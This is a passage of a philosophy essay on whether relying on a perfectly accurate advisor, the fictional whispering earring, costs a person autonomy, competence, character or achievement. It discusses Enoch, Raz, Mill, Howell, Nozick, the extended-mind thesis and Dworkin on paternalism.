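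Garnett thinks Oshana is wrong to locate the Deferential Wife's problem in her husband's power to interfere with her, since he may have no such power. He agrees with Oshana that ruling oneself is partly a matter of not being ruled by others, but he thinks the wife is ruled through her own attitudes. She treats the bare fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's threat gives his victim the same kind of reason, which is equally strong whether he wants her to hand over her ring or stand on one leg. The wife responds to her husband's wishes as the victim responds to the robber's, though her husband makes no threat.

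The wearer does not have this relation to the earring, at least at first. Garnett separates deferring to a person's will from deferring to her judgement. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take medicine X and is then called away. The patient learns from an open email on her screen that she has a grudge against him, hopes X will hurt him, and thinks Y would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will follow her judgement and take Y, against her wishes. A wearer who trusts the earring likewise acts on its judgement about what is good for her, and by stipulation it has no wishes for her to obey. Garnett leaves open whether deferring to someone's judgement can also reduce autonomy.

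The distinction starts to fail at the last stage. The early suggestions all begin with "Better for you if", so she could in principle stop listening if the earring dropped those words and merely gave orders. The clicks are orders, and she would respond to any of them. Like the Deferential Wife, she will now do whatever she is told, but unlike the Wife, she no longer does it for a reason.

### Sovereignty, non-alienation and the link between them

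Enoch introduces his distinction between sovereignty (having the final say) and non-alienation (living by one's deep commitments) with an example about dessert. He imagines caring deeply about keeping to a diet, for the sake of his health and his family, and then giving in to something sweet. Nobody makes him eat it, so he is sovereign, but eating it goes against his commitments. On another occasion his son takes the dessert away over his protests. This time he keeps to the diet, but the decision isn't his. Enoch concludes that autonomy includes both values.

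Enoch thinks these two values are still not enough for full autonomy because of *nudges*, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices without removing any option. Suppose someone keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, and a cafeteria owner who knows this puts the bacon where people are less likely to notice it. He is sovereign, since he can still take the bacon, and he lives by his commitments, since he doesn't take it. Yet Enoch thinks his choice is less autonomous than if he had seen the bacon and resisted. Enoch compares this with a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke, and so not *because* of his skill. Full autonomy likewise requires that someone's life accord with his commitments because he had the say.

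Enoch's test is to ask why the man did not choose the bacon. Without the nudge, it is enough to answer that the choice was his and he keeps kosher, but with it, a good answer has to mention the owner. The loss grows with the nudge's share of the explanation. A sign explaining the arrangement reduces the loss, since the man's decision to walk in then helps to explain why he ate the salad, but Enoch thinks some remains. If the owner merely tells him that a dish contains bacon, there is no loss, because the information enters his reasoning rather than bypassing it. Enoch concedes that this last point relies on more than the link between the two values.

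Open advice that a person can refuse falls between the sign and the information. "There is bacon in the stew" gives an observant diner a fact, and she applies her own commitment to it. "Better for you if you have the salad" gives her a conclusion that somebody else has drawn from her commitment, but she can weigh it, which she can't do with a nudge she hasn't noticed. If someone asked why she had the salad, a fair answer would be that the earring recommended it and she follows its recommendations because they serve what she cares about. Her own say is a large part of that explanation if she considers each suggestion, and a small part if she stopped considering them years ago and is following an old policy.

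This gives an advisor a reason to explain its advice. On the informed-preference account, telling the woman how lonely her evenings would be in the distant job was no better than saying "stay here". If Enoch is right, it is better, because she then stays for her own reasons.

Once following the advice becomes a reflex, the link is more than weakened. The wearer no longer gets to decide what her body does, so she has lost sovereignty over it, even if every movement accords with her commitments. The only decision still hers is the original one to put the earring on. That resembles a diner's decision to walk into the cafeteria with the sign, except that the diner can still choose the bacon once inside.

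One might object that if all this were true, the owner could make his customers more autonomous by putting the bacon right in front of them. Enoch answers that autonomy is valuable but usually not something to aim at, and that it tends to come as a by-product of aiming at other things. He makes a similar point about the archer, who would have an odd fetish if he accepted a lower chance of hitting the target so that a hit would be more fully his own. The answer is sensible, but it weakens the case against the earring, because a wearer who turned down a better breakfast to be more autonomous would be a lot like that archer. Enoch thinks some other decisions are different, and he refers to Joseph Raz to explain which ones.

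### When good advice is not enough

Raz asked how anyone could have a duty to replace her own judgement with another person's. His answer, the *service conception* of authority, is that the role of authorities is to help people do what they already have reason to do. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes its two conditions. The first, the *normal justification thesis*, is that a person is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The second, the *independence condition*, is that conforming to reason on the matter is better than deciding for oneself.

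*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates these conditions with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The board knows more than the members about running a marina, so the first condition holds. A member who doesn't care about slides has nothing to gain from deciding the matter herself, so the second holds too. It might not hold for a member who considered deciding an important exercise of her autonomy.

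An advisor is not an authority in Raz's sense, because nobody has a duty to obey it. Stephen Darwall made this point against Raz with the example of a financial expert. Darwall might do best by following her directives about his retirement savings, but that would not give her a right to command him. McBride reports that Raz agreed. The expert has only epistemic authority, which is a claim to be believed. Once she names a fund and Darwall believes her, he knows what she knows about which fund to choose, and the first condition no longer holds. The same would be true of a wearer who hears "porridge" and believes it.

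Raz's conditions are still useful for deciding when to follow advice. The first concerns whether the advice is good. A perfectly accurate advisor meets it almost by definition, but could still fail because Raz's reasons include moral duties, and the advisor goes by the advisee's own preferences and values. The second condition concerns whether the quality of the advice is enough reason to follow it.

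#### Marriage

Enoch only wants to end up with the right pension, so he can leave that decision to an expert, and doing so may even be an exercise of his autonomy. When it comes to a romantic partner, he thinks it also matters that he chooses for himself, and not just because he probably knows his own tastes.

Enoch considers several explanations for this. One, taken largely from Raz, is that potential partners are good in many different ways, and often none is better than the rest. When reasons do not settle the matter, the choice can be one's own. That seems true, but it is not much of an objection to relying on a perfectly accurate advisor, which would have nothing to recommend in such a case. The hard case is when a particular partner really would be better for her. Enoch thinks it can make sense to refuse help even then, since the other candidate will have good qualities too. But he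 allows that if he were terrible at choosing partners and his mother could guarantee him eternal bliss, it might be rational to let her choose. An earring that is never wrong provides something close to that guarantee.

Another reason to choose a partner for oneself is that the partner may care how the choice was made. A man might reasonably be hurt to learn that his wife accepted him on an earring's recommendation, even if they have been happy since. He wanted her to choose him for what she saw in him, and even an accurate advisor can't do that for her.

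#### Vocation

For many people a job is mainly a way to pay for other things, and choosing one is similar to choosing a pension. The choice of a vocation is harder to leave to an advisor, because a vocation changes what a person cares about. Advice based on the person's present values may then fail to settle the choice, as it did for the woman choosing between becoming a nun and a trader.

Garnett gives the example of a young man who dreams of becoming an architect but takes over the family farm because his father wishes it. He never judges that he chose wrongly, but he often thinks about the life he would have had. An accurate advisor might well have sent him to study architecture. It would have served him better than his father did, but he still would not have reached that career on his own.

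#### Faith

Religious faith is partly a matter of belief, and Enoch doubts that insisting on forming one's own beliefs has any value when someone else is more reliable. Suppose he thinks that a formula is a theorem, and a colleague he knows to be much better at mathematics says it isn't. If he keeps his view for the sake of thinking for himself, he has to believe both that the formula is a theorem and that it probably isn't. Turning down his mother's choice of partner involves no such incoherence. So if faith were only a belief about whether God exists, a person would have no special reason to reach it alone.

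But the earring tells its wearer what is better for her, not what is true. "Better for you if you believe in God" is like Pascal's wager, the argument that believing is a good bet because of what one stands to gain. Enoch uses the wager as an example of a consideration that recommends a belief without being evidence for it. A wearer could go to church on the earring's advice and might come to believe after some years, but she could not reasonably believe on the advice alone. The rest of faith, including trusting God and giving one's life to a religious community, is closer to marriage, and the same reasons for choosing it oneself apply.

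#### The stages in reverse

The independence condition requires comparing the value of doing better with the value of deciding for oneself, and Placani doubts that people can always do this. If the two values have no common measure, a woman may be unable to tell whether the condition holds for decisions about her marriage. It plainly holds for her choice of breakfast, and it would be strange to insist that she must decide for herself whether to contract her biceps by thirty-five percent. Raz's condition therefore counts most strongly against the earring's first stage and hardly at all against its last, whereas most readers object more to the last.

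The likely explanation is that small choices add up. Enoch separates the autonomy of a single choice from the autonomy of a whole life, and finds it plausible that a life without thinking for oneself is poorer for it. He warns that this could lead to a version of Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. In Quinn's story, a man has a device attached to him that delivers an electric current, and he receives a large sum each time he turns it up by a step too small to feel. Every step seems worth taking, but he ends up in agony. A wearer could similarly hand over decisions about breakfast, then her clothes, then her route to work, each time sensibly, until she decided nothing herself. The independence condition would hold for each step but might still fail for all of them together.

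### The accounts applied to the three stages

None of these philosophers discusses the earring. The table gives what their views seem to imply about a wearer who is content with it.

| View | Career advice | Daily choices | Muscle movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt and Dworkin: she endorses her motives | Autonomous | Autonomous | Doubtful, as no motive moves her |
| Westlund: she holds herself answerable | Autonomous if she will answer for following it | The same | Not autonomous if she cannot say what she is doing |
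| Oshana: she has actual control | Autonomous | Autonomous while she can easily refuse | Not autonomous |
| Garnett: she is not under another's will | No loss of this kind | No loss of this kind | Doubtful, as she would obey any click |
| Enoch: her life fits her commitments because she has the say | Little loss if she weighs the advice | More loss as she stops weighing it | Sovereignty lost |
| Raz: it is better to do well than to decide | Fails for a vocation | Holds | Holds for each, doubtful for all |

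### Choosing to delegate

A defender of the earring can reply that delegating is itself an autonomous act, as it is for a patient who agrees to an operation. A climber crossing a glacier steps where her guide tells her to, immediately and without asking why. She is no less autonomous, because she wanted to get across and hired someone who knows where the crevasses are. If she may do this for an afternoon, it is not obvious why she may not do it for longer, or with an advisor who knows about other subjects too.

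Garnett accepts that the choice to delegate can be fully autonomous, but he denies that this makes the resulting life fully autonomous. He imagines a woman who has always dreamt of serving in the army. She enlists freely in wartime, and then she must follow orders and cannot leave, because the army shoots deserters. She has autonomously chosen a less autonomous life. Similarly, a novelist who decides to use another person's plot has made a decision about her own book, but she is less fully its author than if she had devised the plot herself. Garnett thinks that being the author of one's life is part of living well and that it requires autonomy both in one's choices and in the life that results from them, though he allows that a deferential life may still be better on balance than an independent one.

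The comparison with the novelist fits the Deferential Wife better than it fits the wearer. The wife takes her goals from her husband, but the earring works from what the wearer herself cares about. The wearer is more like a novelist whose editor proposes a replacement for every sentence and who always prefers the editor's version. If she reads each replacement before accepting it, it is reasonable to call the book hers, perhaps with a generous acknowledgement of the editor. If she has stopped reading and types whatever the editor dictates, it is much less clear that she is the author, even if it is the book she always wanted to write.

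The delegation reply is convincing for the climber because the guide's job has limits. He chooses the route, not whether she should be a climber, and his instructions stop when they reach the far side. A wearer who used the earring only for her taxes, or took it off at weekends, would be in much the same position. A wearer who permanently hands over every decision has very little left over which to exercise her autonomy. Valdman, who denies that governing oneself has any value of its own, would not see this as a loss.

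Enoch does see value in autonomy, but he is undecided about people who do not care about their own. He suggests that in some such cases it may stop being valuable, or at least stop giving others reason to protect it. If it does stop being valuable, the sister who never minded who made her decisions has lost nothing, and pity for her is misplaced. Someone who disagrees has to explain why self-government would be good for a woman who does not want it, and none of the accounts in the table was designed to do that.

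## The view that the harm is to competence, character and achievement

A boy who hates books loses something if nobody teaches him to read, even if he never minds. People who pity the sister who didn't care who made her decisions may see her the same way. They can say that she can no longer do certain things, that her character has suffered, or that she deserves little credit for her success, without claiming that she fails to govern herself. *Competence* is the ability to judge and decide well without the advisor, and a person can lack it whether or not she wants it.

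### Kant and Mill on the guided life

Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), complained that many people are content to stay minors long after they have grown up. He defined this condition as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. People bring it on themselves when they lack courage or energy rather than understanding. His examples are relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for a diet, and the earring could replace all three.

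Kant blames the guardians too. They tie people to leading-strings, the reins by which adults once held up toddlers, and then warn them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. He thinks the danger is small and people would learn to walk after a few falls. This part of his case has little force against an advisor who is always right. The earring's first suggestion is to take it off, so it does not seem to be trying to keep anyone dependent, and a wearer who learned to decide alone would still decide less well than she could with help. That leaves Kant's claim, which he asserts more than he argues for, that a grown person may put off thinking for himself only for a time, and that giving it up altogether violates the rights of man.

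He does not object to obedience, though. An officer on duty must obey orders and a citizen must pay taxes, but each should be free to publish criticisms of them in his own time. By the same reasoning, a wearer could follow the earring's advice without losing the use of her own understanding if she spent the evening working out why it was right.

John Stuart Mill gives more of an argument in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), where he raises several objections to following custom. A custom may rest on experience that is too narrow or has been misinterpreted. It may be sound in general but unsuitable for a particular person. And even when a custom is sound and suitable, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop the person. Only this last objection applies to the earring, which makes no mistakes and fits its advice to the wearer.

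Mill's reason is that people exercise their powers of perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who chooses his own plan of life needs observation and foresight, the energy to gather what he needs for a decision, the discrimination to make it, and the firmness to stick to it. A wearer who becomes a soldier on the earring's advice still needs firmness to get through training, but she did not need to foresee anything, and by the time she responds to the earring's clicks she needs none of these qualities.

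He then considers a man who is guided safely along a good path without any of these qualities, and asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He says that what people do matters, but so does what kind of people they are. He imagines automatons in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace living men and women with them, even though those people are poor specimens of what they could be.

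The automatons are a poor parallel because Mill's example removes the people who could enjoy the corn, while the wearer is still there to enjoy her family. His question about worth has a different weakness. We might admire a woman who made her own way more than we admire the wearer without thinking that her life went better for her. Mill does call individuality one of the principal ingredients of human happiness, so he can answer that an undeveloped person is missing part of what makes a life good. But a hedonist would ask why the wearer's pleasures should count for less because she did so little to bring them about. To answer, Mill needs the view that developing and using one's abilities is good in itself. Philosophers call this view *perfectionism* and group it with the objective-list accounts.

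### Google Morals

Most of the recent debate about letting others do one's thinking is about moral questions. Robert Howell (2012) begins *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* with the map app on his phone. He depends on it to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which gives the right answer to any moral question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. Howell asks why many people feel that relying on this app would be a bad way to live.

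Howell distinguishes kinds of moral deference by what the person takes on trust. In *empirical* deference, the person trusts the advisor on a matter of fact, as when someone gives up meat because a scientist has told her how much certain animals suffer. In *derivative* deference, the advisor works from the person's own values. For example, a man who thinks he should not lie and should honour his parents might ask his priest what to tell them when they ask whether they were good parents. The priest weighs values that the man already holds. In *foundational* deference, the person adopts a new value because the advisor says so. Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling, and foundational deference the worst.

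The earring's advice is closest to the priest's. It is based on what the wearer cares about, but the earring doesn't tell her which of her values it used or how it weighed them. Howell thinks this kind of ignorance makes derivative deference more troubling, though still less troubling than taking one's values from somebody else.

Howell argues against explaining the unease about Google Morals by the difficulty of checking a moral advisor. On that explanation, we are uneasy because people disagree about morality, the stakes are often high, and advisors may be trying to manipulate us. Howell replies that some moral questions, such as whether to burp at the table, have low stakes, while the strength of the rivets in an aeroplane's wings is a factual question with very high stakes, and nearly everyone defers to engineers about it. Disagreement can't explain the unease either. Almost nobody thinks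 it acceptable to torture people for fun, yet it would be more worrying if someone had to look that up than if they looked up something controversial.

Howell also points out that people can defer to themselves. Suppose a man loses his memory and learns that he used to believe that his wife's name was Lanie and that abortion was wrong. He should take his former self's word about the name. It would be odd for him to adopt the view about abortion in the same way, even though he has no reason to think his former self was manipulating him. If Howell is right, some of what is troubling about moral deference would remain even if the advisor were never wrong.

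#### Understanding and virtue

Alison Hills thinks the missing element is *moral understanding*. Someone who understands why it is wrong to hurt animals can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. A person who got the answer from Google Morals may be unable to do any of this. *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills as saying that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", which is more than having access to one. Hills's survey of the debate, *Moral Testimony* (2013), also discusses whether trusting other people's moral judgements damages one's character.

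Howell accepts that understanding matters but doubts that it is the whole explanation. His character Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel has to ask Google Morals whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, but can then explain the answer's implications at length. Ursula is bad at explaining anything, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Urkel has more of the abilities on Hills's list, but Ursula seems to have something admirable that he lacks.

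Howell's own explanation is that a belief held on somebody's word has too little connection with the rest of a person's character. A generous woman gives money, believes that she should, and feels glad to have done it, and each of these reinforces the others. Deference supplies only the belief. He compares it with being told by an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, which you can believe without wanting to listen to it. Similarly, a man who learns from Google Morals that he should give to strangers might give and feel only the pain of losing the money. He has done the right thing, but not out of generosity, and doing it has not made him more generous.

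On this account, the fault is in the person, not the act. Howell accepts that people should often defer, because they would otherwise do wrong more often, and that children have to. He describes a man called Gary who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust himself to know what it is, so he looks up every moral question. If someone complains that Gary is neglecting his job as a moral agent, like a surgeon who operates with a textbook open beside him, Gary can answer that he never applied for the job and is giving it up. Howell credits him with wanting to do right, but says his actions express only that virtue, and not the honesty or selflessness that would move someone else to do the same things.

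The earring's wearer is somewhat better off than Gary. Suppose it tells her to send her sister some money. Because it works from what she cares about, it presumably recommends this because she loves her sister, and would have recommended something else to a meaner woman. So the gift reflects her character, even though she neither noticed her sister's trouble nor was moved by it before she acted. Howell says that integration comes in degrees and that derivative deference at least leaves a person's basic feelings in harmony with what she does. But that harmony requires her to know what she is doing, and by the stage of clicks she may learn of the gift only when her sister thanks her.

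### Defences of moral deference

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that her argument shows only that relying on moral testimony is often less than ideal, not that it is bad or that we would understand more if we ignored people we know to be reliable. Gopal Sreenivasan's *A Plea for Moral Deference* (2015) develops a similar point into a defence of deference without apologies.

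In Sreenivasan's example, a man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man can offer him the floor of a small flat with a baby in it, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with more room. He has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks his friend Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of such things. She says the hotel would be excessive, and he believes her without seeing why.

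Sreenivasan argues that when a man takes Gina's word, deference itself is not the problem. If he could not have understood the reasons anyway, he could only take her word, guess or do nothing. None of these would give him understanding, so the value of understanding is no objection to taking her word. If he could have worked out the answer, and this would have been best, his mistake was failing to work it out, and he would have made the same mistake by guessing.

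This is convincing about one cousin, but less so about a lifetime of decisions. If the man takes Gina's word about every guest for twenty years, he may well end up unable to understand her reasons, partly because he always took her word. Sreenivasan could still blame the twenty years of not thinking rather than the deference. But that distinction hardly helps a wearer of the earring, who relies on it in order to avoid thinking.

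In *Moral Deference*, Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so taking an expert's word is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. In an example of his that Knutzen reports, Enoch, who is Israeli, tends to get swept along by nationalist feeling when a military conflict breaks out, and to regret it some weeks later. His colleague Alon usually starts with the view that Enoch ends up with. If Enoch has to vote in the first week of a new conflict, he should go by what Alon thinks.

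Knutzen accepts urgent cases like this one, but he denies that people must defer whenever someone else is slightly more likely to be right. He compares moral agents with parents. The fact that another couple would do a better job of raising your children is not a decisive reason to hand them over, and you have reason to try to be a good parent even if your children suffer somewhat from your mistakes. The comparison works well for ordinary differences in skill, but it is less clear how it applies when the difference is very large. A parent who wanted to make the decisions herself, and so refused advice that could spare her child serious harm, would be a bad parent.

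Paulina Sliwa, another defender of moral testimony, discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, Eleanor takes somebody's word on them. People tend to disapprove of her. They do not disapprove of Tom and Sara, a couple in another of Sliwa's cases, which *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* retells. Sara's family is poorer than Tom's and has offered to pay for less than half of the wedding. The couple ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for more.

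One difference is that the couple's question is hard for anybody in their position to judge. Howell thinks that having to ask about something elementary, such as whether suffering is bad, shows that something was already wrong with the person. Relying on the earring doesn't show this. A wearer who asks it about breakfast could have chosen an adequate breakfast herself. Any defect in her character or judgement is more likely to be a result of the reliance than the reason for it.

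In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Sliwa's standard is less demanding, and a wearer who has lived through a marriage and a war has plenty of experience. But Sliwa still treats understanding as an ability, so someone who can no longer tell right from wrong without help has lost it.

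An advisor might avoid much of this by explaining its advice. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can pass on the reasons why something is right, and that the hearer can then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge of these reasons but denies that it can pass on understanding, and so denies that the hearer acts for them in the way that matters. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding too if it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential, which fits what good teachers do. If this is right, an advisor as accurate as the earring could leave the advisee more competent than she was before, provided that it said more than "Better for you if".

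### From moral advice to advice about one's own good

The earring tells its wearer what is better for her, not what is right, so an argument about Google Morals may not apply to it. Knutzen suggests that the argument extends to personal questions. He thinks relying on someone else's word about whether to have chemotherapy, whom to marry, or even how to spend a free afternoon may be problematic, because making up one's own mind about such things has a special importance. He presents this as a hypothesis, and says that defending it would mean finding values that count against deferring in each area.

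Some of the values he finds in the moral case do not carry over well. One is improving shared moral rules, which are often mistaken and which a community can correct better if many people think about them independently. A person does not need such a community to find out what she would like for breakfast. Another is a fuller kind of participation in morality. He imagines a society that ostracises people who don't hop on one foot at bus stops, though nobody knows what the rule is for. Living under such demands would be troubling, and he thinks people should be able to see the point of the moral rules that bind them. A wearer often cannot see the point of the earring's advice either, but she is not bound to follow it, and nobody punishes her for ignoring it.

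Howell's worry about missing feelings is also less serious for a choice like breakfast. Someone who learns on good authority that *Aida* is a great opera may never enjoy it, but a wearer who is advised to have porridge eats it and enjoys it. Over time she may even learn what she likes. Marriage is different, because she is supposed to feel something for the man before the wedding, and being told that he would make her happy does not give her that feeling.

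The case *for* deference is also weaker when a person is deciding about her own life. Enoch's argument depends on a duty not to wrong others, and she wrongs nobody by taking a slightly worse job. She is freer both to rely on and to ignore advice about her own life than advice about other people's.

The argument from understanding carries over best. Suppose the woman offered a highly paid job far from home turns it down because she knows how much she depends on Sunday lunch with her sister. She has learned something she can use when the next offer comes, whereas if she had turned it down because the earring told her to, she would have to ask again. Knutzen makes this point about moral reasoning, where beliefs taken on trust fill gaps but do not help much with new cases. He cites research suggesting that people who look for explanations are more likely to discover general patterns. Experiments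 have to settle whether people who rely on advice lose skill.

The wearer may never suffer from her ignorance while the earring is there to answer each new question, though she would be helpless if she lost it. Other people may suffer from it sooner. Howell remarks that people who defer make poor moral teachers, for instance of their own children, and the same should be true of practical wisdom. The wearers in the story tend to have large families and there is only one earring, so most of their children will have to manage without it. A wearer who has been happily married for thirty years would be unable to tell her daughter how to judge whether a man will make a good husband.

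The earring could tell the mother what to say. If she cares about her daughter's happiness, she will hear the right answer and repeat it, and her daughter will marry well. It is hard to name anything that has gone badly for either of them, but the mother isn't as wise as her daughter believes.

### Results that are not one's own work

Robert Nozick described two machines in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that help separate what the mother has from what she lacks. The *experience machine* gives people any experience they like, such as that of writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

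Nozick's *result machine* is a better comparison for the earring than his experience machine, which philosophers usually bring up against hedonism, because the wearer's husband and children exist and love her. The result machine produces in the world any result that a person would have produced herself. If she would have written a novel, the novel exists and people read it. Nozick thought that something would still be missing, and that the most disturbing thing about such machines is that they live our lives for us.

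He said very little about what the missing thing is. Theories of achievement are attempts to describe it. Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), holds that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process competently causes. A process is difficult if it takes enough effort, and it is competent if the person understands well enough how her actions bring about the result. Someone who bakes a perfect loaf by accident has not achieved it. Bradford gives a perfectionist account of the value of achievements, on which they are good because they exercise the will and the power of reason to a high degree.

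Suppose a wearer runs a successful bakery. If the earring told her only to open a bakery, the business is her achievement as much as anyone's, because she learned about flour and found out whom to trust with the till. If it also told her each day whom to hire and what to charge for rye bread, she still made an effort by getting up at four every morning, but she has little idea why the business did well. If it moved her hands by clicks as she shaped the loaves, she neither tried nor understood. The bakery and her enjoyment of it could be the same in all three cases.

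Thomas Hurka argues in "Games and the Good" (2006) that difficulty can give an activity value even when its product has none. He uses Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. It does not matter whether a golf ball ends up in a hole, and a golfer who only wanted it there could drop it in by hand. She accepts rules that make this harder so that she can play the game. The old book's rule at the end of the earring story, that one must never take the shortest path between two points, suits golf for this reason.

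When the result matters a great deal, as it does in driving an ambulance, hardly anyone thinks people should turn down help for the sake of achieving more. Someone with cancer wants the treatment that works and doesn't care whether her doctor found it difficult. Most activities fall somewhere between driving an ambulance, where the result matters most, and playing golf, where doing it oneself matters most. A man might gladly wear the earring to do his taxes but not to play a video game. He might hesitate to wear it while bringing up his children, because he cares both about how they turn out and about being the one who brings them up.

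An advisor guided by his preferences already takes this hesitation into account, so the achievement view adds something only for people who don't care, like the indifferent sister. Bradford and Hurka can say that she gave up one of the things that make a life good, whether or not she values it, and that an advisor guided only by her preferences would never have warned her. This gives a reason to pity her, which was hard to find in the accounts of autonomy, but it still judges her by a standard she does not share.

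How much the wearer lost is also uncertain. Every achievement depends on help from teachers, tools or unearned talents. An astronomer who needs a computer for her calculations can still discover a planet. If she gets credit for that, a defender of the earring can ask why the wearer gets none for what she does with the earring.

### Whether the competence has only moved

Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this question a theoretical basis in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, like Inga, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. If this is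 right, part of his mind is outside his head. They also allowed that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes might hold some of the customer's beliefs.

By that reasoning, the earring might be part of its wearer's mind, since she always has it with her, trusts it and uses it automatically. If so, she is still competent, but some of her competence is now in the earring. A surgeon who operates flawlessly with a textbook open would likewise count as a flawless surgeon.

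One reason to doubt this is that Otto's notebook contains things he once learned and accepted, whereas the earring supplies conclusions the wearer never reached. Clark and Chalmers mention past acceptance as a feature of Otto's case but are unsure whether it is necessary. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object more generally that a process does not become part of a person's mind just because she interacts with it closely and often. The earring also answered Kadmi's questions for two hours in three languages, which makes it look less like a notebook and more like another mind.

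A defender of the earring, writing on the LessWrong forum in 2026, goes further and suggests that the wearer, whom most readers see as a victim, may have moved from her brain into the earring, which could be better hardware. By the end, her neocortex has wasted away, yet she still loves her family and pursues her old goals. He argues that the information that makes her who she is must be somewhere, and that the earring is the only place left. He appeals to Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On that view, if a system keeps her goals, relationships and judgements about what makes her life go well, it should not matter whether it runs on brain tissue or on a topaz.

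He compares the earring with the jewel in Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990). In the story, everyone carries a jewel, a tiny computer in the skull that receives the same inputs as the brain. A device adjusts the jewel whenever its responses differ from the brain's. After years of this, surgeons remove the brain and let the jewel run the body. The story is frightening because the adjustments fail for one man, and his jewel and brain begin to think different things.

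That failure shows why the jewel is a poor comparison for the earring. The jewel is supposed to do exactly what the brain would have done, while the earring is useful only because it does something different. Critics of the essay made this objection, and the defender replied that his medication for attention deficit disorder also leads him to make better decisions than he otherwise would, without turning him into someone else. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that better decisions are enough to make a different person. But the medication doesn't tell him what to decide. He still makes up his own mind, more easily than before.

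The argument about the missing neocortex is weaker than it looks, because knowing what would be best for someone does not require being her. A scientist who could predict everything an ant did would not have the ant's mind inside his own. The earring needs to know only what will make its wearer happiest, and it need not preserve her sense of humour if she would be happier with a different one. If the defender is right, she loses nothing and gains a better mind, but if he is wrong, she may have lost much more than her competence, because his own account of what happened to her brain implies that little of her is left.

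One of the essay's critics objected that if Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, copied the moves of the engine Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. A defender of the extended-mind view could answer that Carlsen and the engine together are playing superb chess. But a beginner who copied Stockfish would make the same moves and win the same games. Nobody believes this would make him as good as Carlsen, as it would if the engine's skill counted as the skill of whoever copied it.

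The defender answered that people who enjoy playing chess should play it, and people who only want to win should use the engine. This is sensible advice, and it fits the view that someone who gets what she wants loses nothing. In giving it, the defender also concedes that playing is different from winning and that the engine provides only the win. With her taxes, the wearer probably wants only a good result. Marriage is more like playing chess, because much of what people want from it is to be the one who notices that their partner is upset and thinks of something to say.

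Strong players use engines mostly between games. They look at a move they would not have considered, try to work out what it accomplishes, and play the next game without help. A wearer could study "become a soldier" the same way, and perhaps "have the porridge". She could not do this with a click that contracts her biceps, because there is nothing in it for her to work out.

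## Whether giving or withholding such advice is paternalistic

Withholding advice can be paternalistic, though people who worry about paternalism mostly have in mind those who press advice on others. Suppose you asked a friend a question about your career, and she knew the right answer but kept it from you so that you would get better at answering such questions yourself. She would be overriding your request for the sake of your own improvement. A chess teacher who switches the engine off during a lesson also makes her pupil think for himself, but he has no complaint because he came to her to improve. If competence matters as much as Mill thought, a well-meaning advisor will sometimes be tempted to say too little.

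### Asked, unasked, hard to refuse, withheld

Advice is paternalistic, on Gerald Dworkin's definition, if it interferes with someone without her consent and for her own good. Suppose the brother of the woman with the two job offers knows that the job near home would suit her better by her own standards.

If a woman asks her brother which job to take and he tells her, he has not acted paternalistically, because she consented and an answer she wanted does not interfere with anything. Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes good done to people at their request from good thrust upon them against their will. How often she asks makes no difference. If she called him about every decision for forty years, we might worry about how she was living, but she would have no complaint against him.

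If he rings her with advice she did not ask for, he acts without her consent and for her good. But he does not interfere with her, because she has the same options as before and knows more about them, so unasked advice is not paternalistic by this definition. In a 2014 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dworkin wrote that information and good arguments are normally "the contrast class to paternalistic acts".

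The brother could also make his advice hard to refuse. He might write her acceptance letter for the job near home and tell her he will post it on Friday unless she objects. This is the kind of nudge that Enoch thinks weakens the link between a person's choices and her life. Dworkin doubts that most nudges meet his first condition for paternalism, since a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't restrict anyone's liberty. He says defenders of nudging could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" without losing anything important. But he takes hidden influences more seriously, and discusses the suggestion that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if learning of the influence would lead her to reject it and stop it from working.

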